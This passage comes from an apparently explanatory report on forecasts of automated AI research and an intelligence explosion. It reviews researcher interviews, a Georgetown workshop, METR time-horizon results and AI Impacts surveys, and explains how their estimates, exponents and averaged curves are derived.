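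Estimates for allocation range from 5 per cent to a factor of 100. One participant said that labs already work hard to keep their chips busy, particularly for large runs. Another considered the whole organisation, including teams that pursue projects of doubtful value and executives who can't keep up with the information they need. Copies of one model might coordinate better than people do, but another participant warned that they might also get in each other's way and spend their time reviewing each other's code.

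The individual gains don't match the overall estimates. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet this person expected AI progress to go 3 to 10 times faster, so most of the speed-up must come from something else, perhaps better ideas. Researcher 3's gains from bugs, design and scale alone multiply to between 40 and 200, far above the overall estimate of 20. Multiplying the gains may overstate their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested separately, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

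Participants also mentioned work that needs few large experiments. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little extra training, uses only a small fraction of a lab's compute, and one participant thought that a shortage of talent holds it back more than a shortage of chips. The same goes for scaffolding, the prompts and software around a model that help it carry out long tasks. Another proposal was to have most of the copies write synthetic training data. The copies would work together in a kind of bureaucracy to produce better work than any single copy could, and the company would train the next model to imitate that work. This proposal seems to need little compute partly because the scenario provides extra chips to run the copies. In a real company, a million AI workers writing training data would compete with the experiments for compute.

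### What the scenario leaves out

The interviewers found all five participants through their own professional networks, and think the participants' views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress over the next decade. The answers may also not be entirely independent. One participant was "glad to hear" that other people considered compute a bottleneck, so the interviewer had evidently mentioned this, though perhaps only at the end.

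One participant objected that AI systems would be much better than their human colleagues at some tasks and worse at others, and would never simply be faster versions of them. If they were worse at choosing experiments, which Owen's interviewees thought harder to automate than coding, the company would have more code than it had chips to run, and a smaller speed-up than these estimates suggest. The interviewers add that some work, such as maintaining data centres or meeting people outside the company, might still need humans.

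The estimates assume that compute keeps growing on its recent trend, which probably makes them too low over long horizons. Participants expected the company to use its new workforce to get more compute, either by designing better chips or by hiring out AI workers and buying chips with the proceeds. But more chips would not help with everything. One participant pointed out that robotics depends on data from the physical world, and that more thinking can't do much to speed up its collection. The participant suggested that the best use of the extra labour might be to build laboratories that return results faster.

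### From speed-ups to an exponent

To compare these answers with other estimates, it helps to turn them into a single number. Suppose the speed of AI progress varies as the amount of research labour raised to a power *a*. A 900-fold increase in labour then gives a speed-up of 900^*a*, so

*a* = ln(speed-up) / ln(900)

For a speed-up of 2, the exponent is 0.69/6.80, or about 0.10. For a speed-up of 20, it is 3.00/6.80, or about 0.44. Economists call this exponent an elasticity, which here means that 1 per cent more labour makes progress 0.10 or 0.44 per cent faster. If a lab doubled its research staff without buying more chips, its progress would be 7 per cent faster in the first case and 36 per cent faster in the second.

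The formula treats 30 copies and a 30-fold increase in thinking speed as equivalent, but 30 people have to divide up the work and explain it to each other, which one person thinking 30 times faster avoids. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, allow for this by using an exponent of only 0.3 for growth in staff beyond 4,000, so 30 times the staff speeds up research by a factor of 2.8. If thinking speed also counted in full, the scenario would give a speed-up of more than 80. The participants' lower numbers reflect how much they expected waiting for experiments to slow research.

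A power law also has no upper limit. In his note for Forethought, Davidson considers a formula that does have one, and which some fast-takeoff models use in place of a power law. With compute fixed at today's level and *L* times as much labour, the speed-up is

(½ + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *ρ* describes how well labour can replace compute. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is 2 for *ρ* = −1 and 32 for *ρ* = −0.2. A participant who expects a speed-up of 2 could therefore believe in an exponent of 0.10 or in a *ρ* of −1. With 900 times the labour the two give practically the same answer. With a million times the labour, the power law gives a speed-up of 4, while the other formula is still stuck at 2.

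Estimates from the wider economy put *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks *ρ* for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, because a cap below 10 times seems implausible to him even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. He is right that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and that they shouldn't be extrapolated to a millionfold change. But his judgement of what is plausible comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, so it isn't an independent check on the interviews.

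Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company worse off than today's. It has the same total compute as a normal lab, but a fifth of the staff, nobody above the current median in ability, and one week instead of a year. They guess that the normal lab could make the same progress in a tenth of the time or less. By analogy, a company with 50 times the normal lab's staff, all world-class researchers with 50 times as long to think, should progress at least 10 times faster than the normal lab. Their best guess is 20 times faster.

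One objection is that labs have already balanced their spending on staff and chips, so adding far more labour alone would hardly help. Similarly, a wheat farmer who loses most of the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times more water hardly increases the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's balance happened to be where extra labour stops helping. Their argument makes a sharp limit at the present level less likely, but it doesn't show how quickly returns fall beyond it.

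Nobody has experienced a 900-fold increase in labour or done a year's research in a week. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers about smaller increases instead, such as how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Some managers have seen their teams double within a year, and may well know whether the work sped up by 7 per cent or by 36 per cent.

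## Interviews and an expert workshop in 2025

Forethought's five interviewees had to assume that AI had automated AI research. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether this would happen, by what route, and what might prevent it. Owen had published his eight interviews a year earlier. By the time of the new interviews, many technical staff at frontier labs spent much of their time working with AI tools, according to Toner and colleagues, so participants could draw on much more experience than Owen's could. The Georgetown workshop in July 2025 brought together experts with opposing views to find out exactly what they disagreed about.

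### Twenty-five researchers and fourteen questions

Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier labs, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four others had previously worked at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The other five were two research scientists at large technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at nonprofits.

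Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI designing better AI, which in turn designs better AI). Another eight came from conference workshops on topics such as AI agents for science. The remaining ten came through professional contacts or earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. Asking for dissenters probably widened the range of arguments. But people who have published on recursive self-improvement, even critically, are not typical AI researchers, and one PhD student in the sample doubted that most AI researchers think about the subject at all.

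Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions about how AI would speed up AI research, how companies would use AI systems that can do so, and what risks would follow. The interviewers defined these systems as ones "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They chose a broad definition to avoid steering people, but it is easy to meet, and according to the workshop, frontier labs had already met it. One participant could have been thinking of a good coding assistant and another of a company with no human researchers. The interviewers may still have steered participants by asking whether they had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, before asking about feedback loops.

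Field read the transcripts, tagged recurring ideas and grouped them into themes. Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants into the categories shown in the study's figures. It received one anonymised transcript at a time, and under the published sample prompt it had to give a category, supporting quotations, and whether the person stated the position outright or only implied it. The quotations let a person check Claude's choices, but the study doesn't measure how often a second coder would have agreed. Some of the counts also conflict. Field and colleagues write in one place that all but one participant accepted that AI could improve itself autonomously, and in another that two clearly dismissed the idea.

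### From faster coding to the whole research loop

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. At first, AI makes researchers faster but needs supervision. One frontier-lab researcher expected a tool that would make coding five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a project that is 60 per cent coding would then go about 1.9 times as fast. Later, AI completes whole sub-tasks on its own while people choose the direction. Finally, it runs complete research cycles. One professor expected that people would then be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them.

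Field and colleagues arranged these answers into three stages, but the first two are hard to tell apart. They illustrate both with remarks by the same researcher, who mentions a fivefold gain in speed for one and a three- to fivefold gain for the other. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay written a year after the interviews, separates the stages more clearly. In the essay, the AI collaborator also makes design decisions and poses research problems, and full automation has arrived when results get better without human oversight. A lab could test for this by running similar projects with and without human review. In this version, AI starts to take over coming up with ideas while people are still in charge, so the order is less strict than "first the coding, then the ideas".

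Participants disagreed most about the last step. One frontier-lab researcher thought it was small, because a model that is very good at coding is already nearly good enough for AI research. A professor said AI could search through all the choices that affect a model's performance, such as training settings, and keep whatever improved the result. With enough compute, this search would gradually automate what researchers do now, and the professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Field's essay mentions a small working example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent repeatedly changes some code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change.

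On this view, AI doesn't need much research taste because it can try so many things. But every attempt uses compute, which Forethought's interviewees expected to be the main limit even with unlimited labour. This kind of search is therefore more convincing for improvements that show up in experiments using little compute than for a new architecture or training method that has to be tested at large scale.

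### Producing ideas and judging them

The 15 participants who distinguished ideation from execution included optimists and sceptics, and they used different words for what AI lacked. Many said "creativity", while a forecaster described experiment selection, or research taste, as a separate cluster of skills from implementation.

Two participants thought that AI can already generate any number of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones, and machine learning models tend to learn what is common in their data rather than what is exceptional.

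Some invented numbers show why judgement could matter more than output. Suppose that one idea in a hundred is good, that AI produces a thousand ideas, and that the lab has enough chips to test 20. Testing 20 at random would find 0.2 good ideas on average. Now add an AI judge that passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 8 good ideas and 198 bad ones, so 20 tests find about 0.8 good ideas. If the judge wrongly passes only 2 per cent of the bad ideas, 20 tests find almost six. Producing ten thousand ideas instead of one thousand changes none of these results, because the proportion of good ideas among those that pass stays the same. (More ideas would help if the judge could also rank the ones it passed.)

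A frontier-lab researcher argued that a model cannot improve itself until it crosses a certain threshold, and that one sign of having crossed it is the ability to rank its own answers. The researcher said that models could not do this until recently, and that human time stops being a constraint once they can. According to Toner and colleagues, AI companies already use models as judges on a massive scale, for example to filter training data and grade solutions to problems. A model grading a solution can often compare it with a known answer, but no such answer exists for research ideas that no one has tried.

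The lack of an answer key also makes the skill hard to train. Field writes that even veteran researchers cannot reliably pick out the ideas that will change a field, so there is little data for a model to learn from. In the essay, Field reports that sceptics most often said general intelligence may need a breakthrough that larger models and more training will not produce by themselves. Unlike optimists, sceptics think that field-changing ideas differ in kind, and not only in degree, from what models do now.

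### Frontier labs and universities

The interviewers asked whether there was already a fairly clear and continuous path to automated AI research or whether large obstacles remained. Field later counted 21 people who answered clearly, 12 of whom expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. The answers varied with where people worked.

| Where they worked | People interviewed | View of the path |
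|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Formerly at frontier labs | 4 | Mixed |
| Universities | 9 | Widely spread, several seeing major obstacles |
| Other companies and nonprofits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

The division has clear exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One frontier-lab researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working, and expected a much more gradual process.

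Lab researchers attributed the difference mainly to what they had seen. One, who had since left their lab, described comparing AI with what it had been two years earlier, and two years before that, and remembering all the arguments against further progress that had turned out to be false. Every interviewee at a frontier lab also reported regular internal discussions of recursive self-improvement, which they said their companies encouraged. Academics had often given the subject little thought. If experience explains the difference, academics' views should move closer to those of lab researchers as they get access to better models.

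Participants at the labs also mentioned self-selection. People who believe in the technology are more likely to leave a university for a frontier lab, so the two groups would disagree even if they had seen the same evidence. In that case, the gap is not evidence that either group is right.

The academics described a culture of scepticism. The field has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards criticism. One professor said people assume that a colleague who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Anonymity would have made it safer for academics to admit unpopular beliefs, but they had still spent years with little reason to think the question through.

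More sceptical participants pointed out that frontier labs depend on investors, who reward big promises. This incentive explains executives' public statements better than it explains anonymous interviews, though employees may come to believe what their company has a financial reason to say. The four former lab researchers had also chosen to join a lab and had watched its progress from inside. If selection and experience fully explained current staff's views, the former staff should have shared them, but their views were mixed. Four people are too few to establish much, and some may have left because they already had doubts.

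The divide may also be partly regional. A professor from China said that people there considered an intelligence explosion remote and that Chinese AI companies cared mostly about applications. Several participants with European perspectives described similar scepticism. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative because they have little of it.

### Limits and milestones

Sixteen of the 25 participants named something that could slow or change the path to autonomous AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more spending would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. Five mentioned the quantity or quality of data, and one of them thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go. As in Owen's study, these counts show only how many people mentioned a limit.

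Sixteen participants also expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. The interviewers had asked participants whether they were sceptical of any part of the idea, so this count probably overstates how many had serious doubts. Field concludes that participants accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound.

Participants agreed more about risk. Twenty placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, mainly because it could speed up all the others. Participants were divided over fixed "red lines" that would trigger a government response, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. Many expected labs to keep their best research models to themselves. The study's abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, while its results section reports half of the 20 who answered clearly. Adding the six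 people who gave a mixed answer brings the second count to only 16.

In 22 interviews, participants discussed what evidence would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, the most of any category. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error, which the professor thought would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. Five participants wanted a demonstration, even an unreliable one, such as an AI system training a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself. Others suggested measuring how much faster researchers work, and one would look for a tenfold gain.

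Fewer milestones concerned judgement. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at evaluating research ideas in areas they had not been trained on. The PhD student who described the long tail would be impressed if AI proposed the next major method for improving models after their initial training and showed that it worked on a model with around 30 billion parameters. The student doubted that current language models could produce field-changing ideas, but expected AI to make training significantly more efficient within a year or two.

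One frontier-lab researcher guessed that AI agents were perhaps five doublings away from a 40-hour time horizon. Time horizons were then doubling about every four months. At that rate, five doublings would take 20 months, so agents would reach 40 hours in the spring of 2027.

The milestone arrived about half a year early. In November 2026, METR, which measures time horizons, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from public models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

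However, a 40-hour horizon means less than it may seem to. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its usual figure is for a success rate of only 50 per cent. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity whose solutions a program can check. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so a colleague who knows the code would often need less time.

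METR's update also included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The calendar forecast held up, and so did the distinction that 15 participants had drawn between ideas and execution. A reader could treat either result as decisive, depending on whether they think AI research is nearly all coding or depends on judgement.

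By August 2026, Field found the case for concern "harder to dismiss" than before the interviews, but was still unsure what recursive self-improvement would look like. The essay gives three reasons why AI should improve faster at AI research than at other work: programs are easy to check, leading companies are aiming for it, and each improvement yields a better tool for making the next. The first reason is strong for code but much weaker for ideas, as Field's remarks about the missing answer key suggest. Field also lists top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones AI has passed since the interviews, but one participant had already cited that result during an interview, so it isn't new evidence. The AI Scientist's workshop paper is better evidence because it concerns research itself.

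### What the workshop agreed on

The closed-door Georgetown workshop lasted a day and a half. Participants included AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, some of whom later helped write the report. Toner and colleagues summarise points of agreement and disagreement but don't say how many people held each view.

The guests agreed that frontier labs already used their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to build better ones, and most expected this to increase. One successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. An employee of a frontier lab was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than one person could have built. The guests also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare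 for it, but their estimates of its likelihood varied widely.

People with strong views about the future mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Toner and colleagues found that behind these camps lay the four pictures of automation described earlier, which lead to very different places:

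| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research | Role left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | The gain in research productivity grows from perhaps 20 per cent to 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but its results are too small to sustain further gains | Shrinks, while capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Coding and experiments speed up, but tasks such as devising new research programmes hold back the rest | Remains central |
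| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution | Remains central, with changing tasks |

All four pictures begin similarly, with AI taking over more of the coding and experiments. The collaboration that Field's participants described would fit any of them. People who see major obstacles mainly expect this early stage to last much longer.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that grew out of the workshop, members of both camps say they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They disagree about what happens once AI can do virtually everything people can. The camp that expects an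 explosion thinks progress will then accelerate sharply, while the other thinks AI would still need slow real-world feedback to get that far.

### Why new evidence might not settle the matter

If the two camps expect the same things in the next few years, then observing those things cannot tell anyone which camp is right. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For a piece of evidence *E*,

odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | fast) / P(*E* | slow)

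Here P(*E* | fast) is the probability of seeing *E* if the fast view is right, and P(*E* | slow) is the probability if the slow view is right. Suppose somebody thinks the fast view is three times as likely as the slow one, and AI then passes a coding test that both views gave a 90 per cent chance. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at three to one. Field's participants mentioned coding milestones, including long software tasks, most often. Both camps expected progress in coding, so passing those milestones should change few people's views.

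Toner and colleagues add that both camps can explain away results they did not expect. In 2025, for example, AI models often struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress could answer that the models only need better software for the job and will then catch up quickly. As AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress see it speeding up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress reply that AI has been taking the tasks that are easy to describe and check, and is getting closer to its limit. Until a bottleneck appears, nobody can tell whether it doesn't exist or hasn't started to matter yet.

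The workshop report sorts research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. The writers knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warned that there might be little sign of progress there until shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from each level to the next. This helps if the levels are about equally far apart, but the two camps disagree about whether they are.

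Some observations would be more informative because the four pictures differ about them. If researchers keep finding new work that only they can do after AI takes over their old tasks, the expanding pie becomes more plausible. If a lab gives a growing share of its compute to AI-designed experiments, its managers have evidently begun to trust AI's research taste. A lab that lays off junior engineers while hiring scientists probably expects to automate execution soon, but not ideation. However, hiring might change too late to serve as a warning if AI progresses so fast that employees run out of work before labs adjust their staffing plans.

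The companies hold most of this information and release it voluntarily and inconsistently. Toner and colleagues therefore recommend more disclosure, though access alone may not be enough. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw internal evidence that Anthropic would not let them publish. They report that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

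## Mass questionnaires of published AI researchers

AI Impacts contacts researchers solely because they have recently published at a leading AI venue, whereas Field and colleagues sought people who had thought about automated AI research. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote on the AI Impacts blog that the 2024 results were "coming soon", so the forecasts published by then came from the first three rounds.

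No other study shows what so many AI researchers expect. The study's most quoted dates are among its least reliable results, because wording changes that should make no difference can move them by decades. The order in which respondents expect AI to master research tasks is easier to believe.

### Who answered which questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two best-known machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version October 2025) covers the next two rounds. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, and 17 per cent took part. In 2023 they added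 four more venues and wrote to all the authors whose email addresses they could find. They also offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

Response rates of 15 to 21 per cent are normal for large expert surveys, but they could bias the results if people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. The invitations therefore described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, since just 7.6 per cent in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would reach human level.

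The under-representation of industry is another bias, and it matters more for forecasts about AI research. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the 2025 interviews, staff at frontier labs were much more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated research. If lab staff already thought so in 2023, a survey that under-represents industry would produce dates that are somewhat too late. But industry includes many companies besides the frontier labs, so the size of the effect is hard to guess.

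In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group about human-level AI at all tasks and another about occupations. The occupation questions got only 774 usable answers. Each respondent was also asked about four of 39 narrower tasks, so each task has about 250 forecasts. Because the groups were assigned at random, if two groups give very different answers to different wordings of the same question, the wording is probably the cause.

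### Four forecasts about AI research

Three of the 39 tasks are part of AI research, and AI Impacts asked about them only in 2023. The preprint of the same paper gives the expected dates (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The table also includes the occupation of AI researcher, which has been in the survey since 2016. For each item, the table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance.

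| Item | What AI has to do | 50 per cent year, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | Given a one-sentence description, "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans", and improve its score on a benchmark chosen beforehand | By 2028 |
| Replicate a paper | Take a study from a leading machine learning conference and "replicate the study without more input from humans", to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 |
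| Produce a paper | Given a research question in one sentence, run a study "that would inform the answer" and write it up well enough for a leading conference to accept, again without more human input | 2042 |
| AI researcher | Do the whole job "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Between 2050 and 2116 |

The last entry is a range because Grace and colleagues plot this forecast on a chart without printing the year. The chart lists milestones by date and places AI researcher after surgeon and after the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, which respondents expected in 2050, but before the automation of every occupation, which they expected in 2116.

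AI Impacts counted each of the three tasks as "feasible" once a lab with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible before any AI system has done it. The standard for the occupation is stricter, since AI has to do the work better and more cheaply than human researchers.

Respondents expected AI to fine-tune a model first, then replicate a study, then carry out a new one. Owen's interviewees would have predicted roughly this order, since each task leaves more decisions to the AI. But the order is not very strong support for their view, because an AI system that can run a new study and write it up to conference standard could probably replicate an old one too, so almost any sensible respondent would put replication first. The seven-year gap between these two tasks is more informative, because it suggests that respondents thought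 having to design the study made the task substantially harder.

None of the three tasks includes choosing what to study. Even for the new paper, somebody gives the AI a research question. The survey therefore has separate dates for several kinds of execution but none for ideation, which it covers only as part of the whole occupation. The closest it gets to testing ideation is a mathematical task, in which AI has to think of and prove theorems worthy of a top journal. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to do this in 22 years, three years later than they expected the machine learning paper.

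### How the dates moved

| 50 per cent chance that machines can do | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| The occupation of AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | About 22 years later than in 2023 | Between 2050 and 2116 |

Grace and colleagues break down the 2016 forecast for when the job of AI researcher will be automated by where respondents were undergraduates. Those who studied in Europe expected automation in 80 years, those in Asia in 109 and those in North America in 124. Only about a hundred people answered the questions on occupations, so the regional figures are based on very few answers.

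Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 35 years). This average excludes the most extreme answers and covers only the half of respondents who estimated years instead of probabilities. The forecast moved 6 years earlier for surgeons and 3.5 for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. The addition of four conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because that year the forecasts of authors from the new conferences and the original two differed by less than half a year on this question.

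ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, which gave respondents good reason to revise their forecasts, but a forecast that moves 22 years in about fourteen months was never very firm. The long-term trend is also less regular than the last two rounds suggest. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. AI researcher was the only one of the four named occupations whose forecast date moved earlier over the whole period.

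Respondents may have overrated the difficulty of their own work. AI Impacts also asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often named jobs in the "Computer and Mathematical" category, ahead of those in science, medicine and management. But there is a reasonable argument for putting AI research near the end, because AI that could do all of it could presumably also work out how to automate the remaining jobs.

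### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts calculates the 50 per cent years in these tables from respondents' answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a number of years, and AI Impacts turns the pairs into a curve showing how the chance of the milestone rises over time. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

Take an invented respondent who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 8 years, a 50 per cent chance within 25 years and a 90 per cent chance within 60. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100 per cent. Two numbers fix the curve: its shape and its scale. The computer looks for the pair that minimises

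(*F*(8) − 0.1)² + (*F*(25) − 0.5)² + (*F*(60) − 0.9)²

where *F*(*t*) is the curve's probability after *t* years. A shape of 2 and a scale of 15 years come very close to the best fit, and the curve is then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/15)e^(−*t*/15)

The curve gives 10.0, 49.6 and 90.8 per cent at the three points. It also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as 14 per cent within 10 years, 38 per cent within 20 and 85 per cent within 50. AI Impacts needs full curves to combine the answers from the two halves of its respondents, because it asks one half about fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

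A curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points, so some respondents are harder to fit than this one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found extremely poor fits for more than 15 per cent of them. One person gave a milestone a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. Because the formula uses squared differences, this counts as a small error, even though it cuts the chance of the milestone not happening by then from one in ten to one in five thousand. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the average forecast hardly changed.

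The averaging matters much more. For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all the respondents' probabilities:

average(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Suppose that only three people answer the survey in 2023. Two agree with the invented respondent, whose curve reaches 50 per cent in 2048, and the third writes "never". AI Impacts replaces "never" with 100 million years, so the third curve stays at practically zero. The mean of the three curves then reaches 50 per cent only when the other two reach 75 per cent, which takes 40 years. The published date would be 2063, whereas the median of the three curves would give 2048.

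Individual researchers' probabilities for the automation of every occupation by 2080 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 per cent. An average of 50 per cent in 2116 therefore doesn't mean that a typical researcher sees an even chance that machines will be able to do every job by then. The mean forecast doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median ignores how sure the sceptics are. It would be the same if the third respondent above had said 100 years instead of never. No method can produce a consensus among respondents who disagree, so the spread of their answers deserves as much attention as the central date.

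### Questions that should have had the same answer

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would happen within given numbers of years. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions, but in 2023 the first group's forecast reached a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, comes from combining the two forecasts.

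The effect is just as clear before any curve fitting. The median respondent in the first group expected a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, while the median estimate in the second group was 30 per cent for the same period. All three rounds show the same pattern. The years listed in the question may have influenced what people considered a reasonable answer. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

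The second effect, the gap between tasks and occupations, is larger. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" and 2116, 69 years later, for machines that do the same for every occupation. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the two earlier rounds.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them how much human work is hard to automate. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that respondents may have associated occupations with physical work, or may have thought about when employers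 would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

In a third approach, AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, rather than asking for a date. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the forecast for tasks than to the one for occupations. But progress in an area such as speech recognition is a poor guide to the automation of surgery, so this result doesn't establish which wording is better.

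### Choosing a date for automated AI research

AI Impacts asked about AI researchers as an occupation immediately before it asked about all occupations, so whatever pushes back the dates for occupations probably affects this one too. The forecast for AI researchers contradicts the forecast for tasks. Respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, which would include every task in AI research. But another random group from the same population didn't expect machines to be able to replace AI researchers until after 2050. The contradiction was larger in 2016, when respondents expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 45 years but to replace AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on the respondents' region. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at everything within 30 years, but to take another 79 years to do the job of an AI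 researcher.

A writer can therefore choose among at least three dates for the automation of AI research from the 2023 survey: 2042 for a conference paper, 2047 for every task, or some time after 2050 for the occupation. Changing the format from years to probabilities could move any of them by a decade or more. Writers seem to make such choices. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one also gave the later date, for occupations.

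Adamczewski recommends treating tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and reporting a range. Combining the answers and using the median instead of the mean gives a 20 per cent chance that machines can do everything by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range leaves out most of the disagreement between individuals. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1 per cent and another quarter gave one above 60 per cent. Nobody has published an equivalent range for the occupation of AI researcher, but there is no reason to expect it to be narrower.

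This wide range accurately describes what researchers believed, but that doesn't mean they were right. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, which is one reason later studies recruited superforecasters.

Comparisons between forecasts that used the same question wording are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Even if the format adds ten years to the forecast for every task, respondents still expect AI to replicate a paper before it can produce one. Similarly, the forecast for automating AI researchers moved decades earlier between 2022 and 2023, and wording can't explain the shift because AI Impacts kept the question the same.

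### The intelligence explosion
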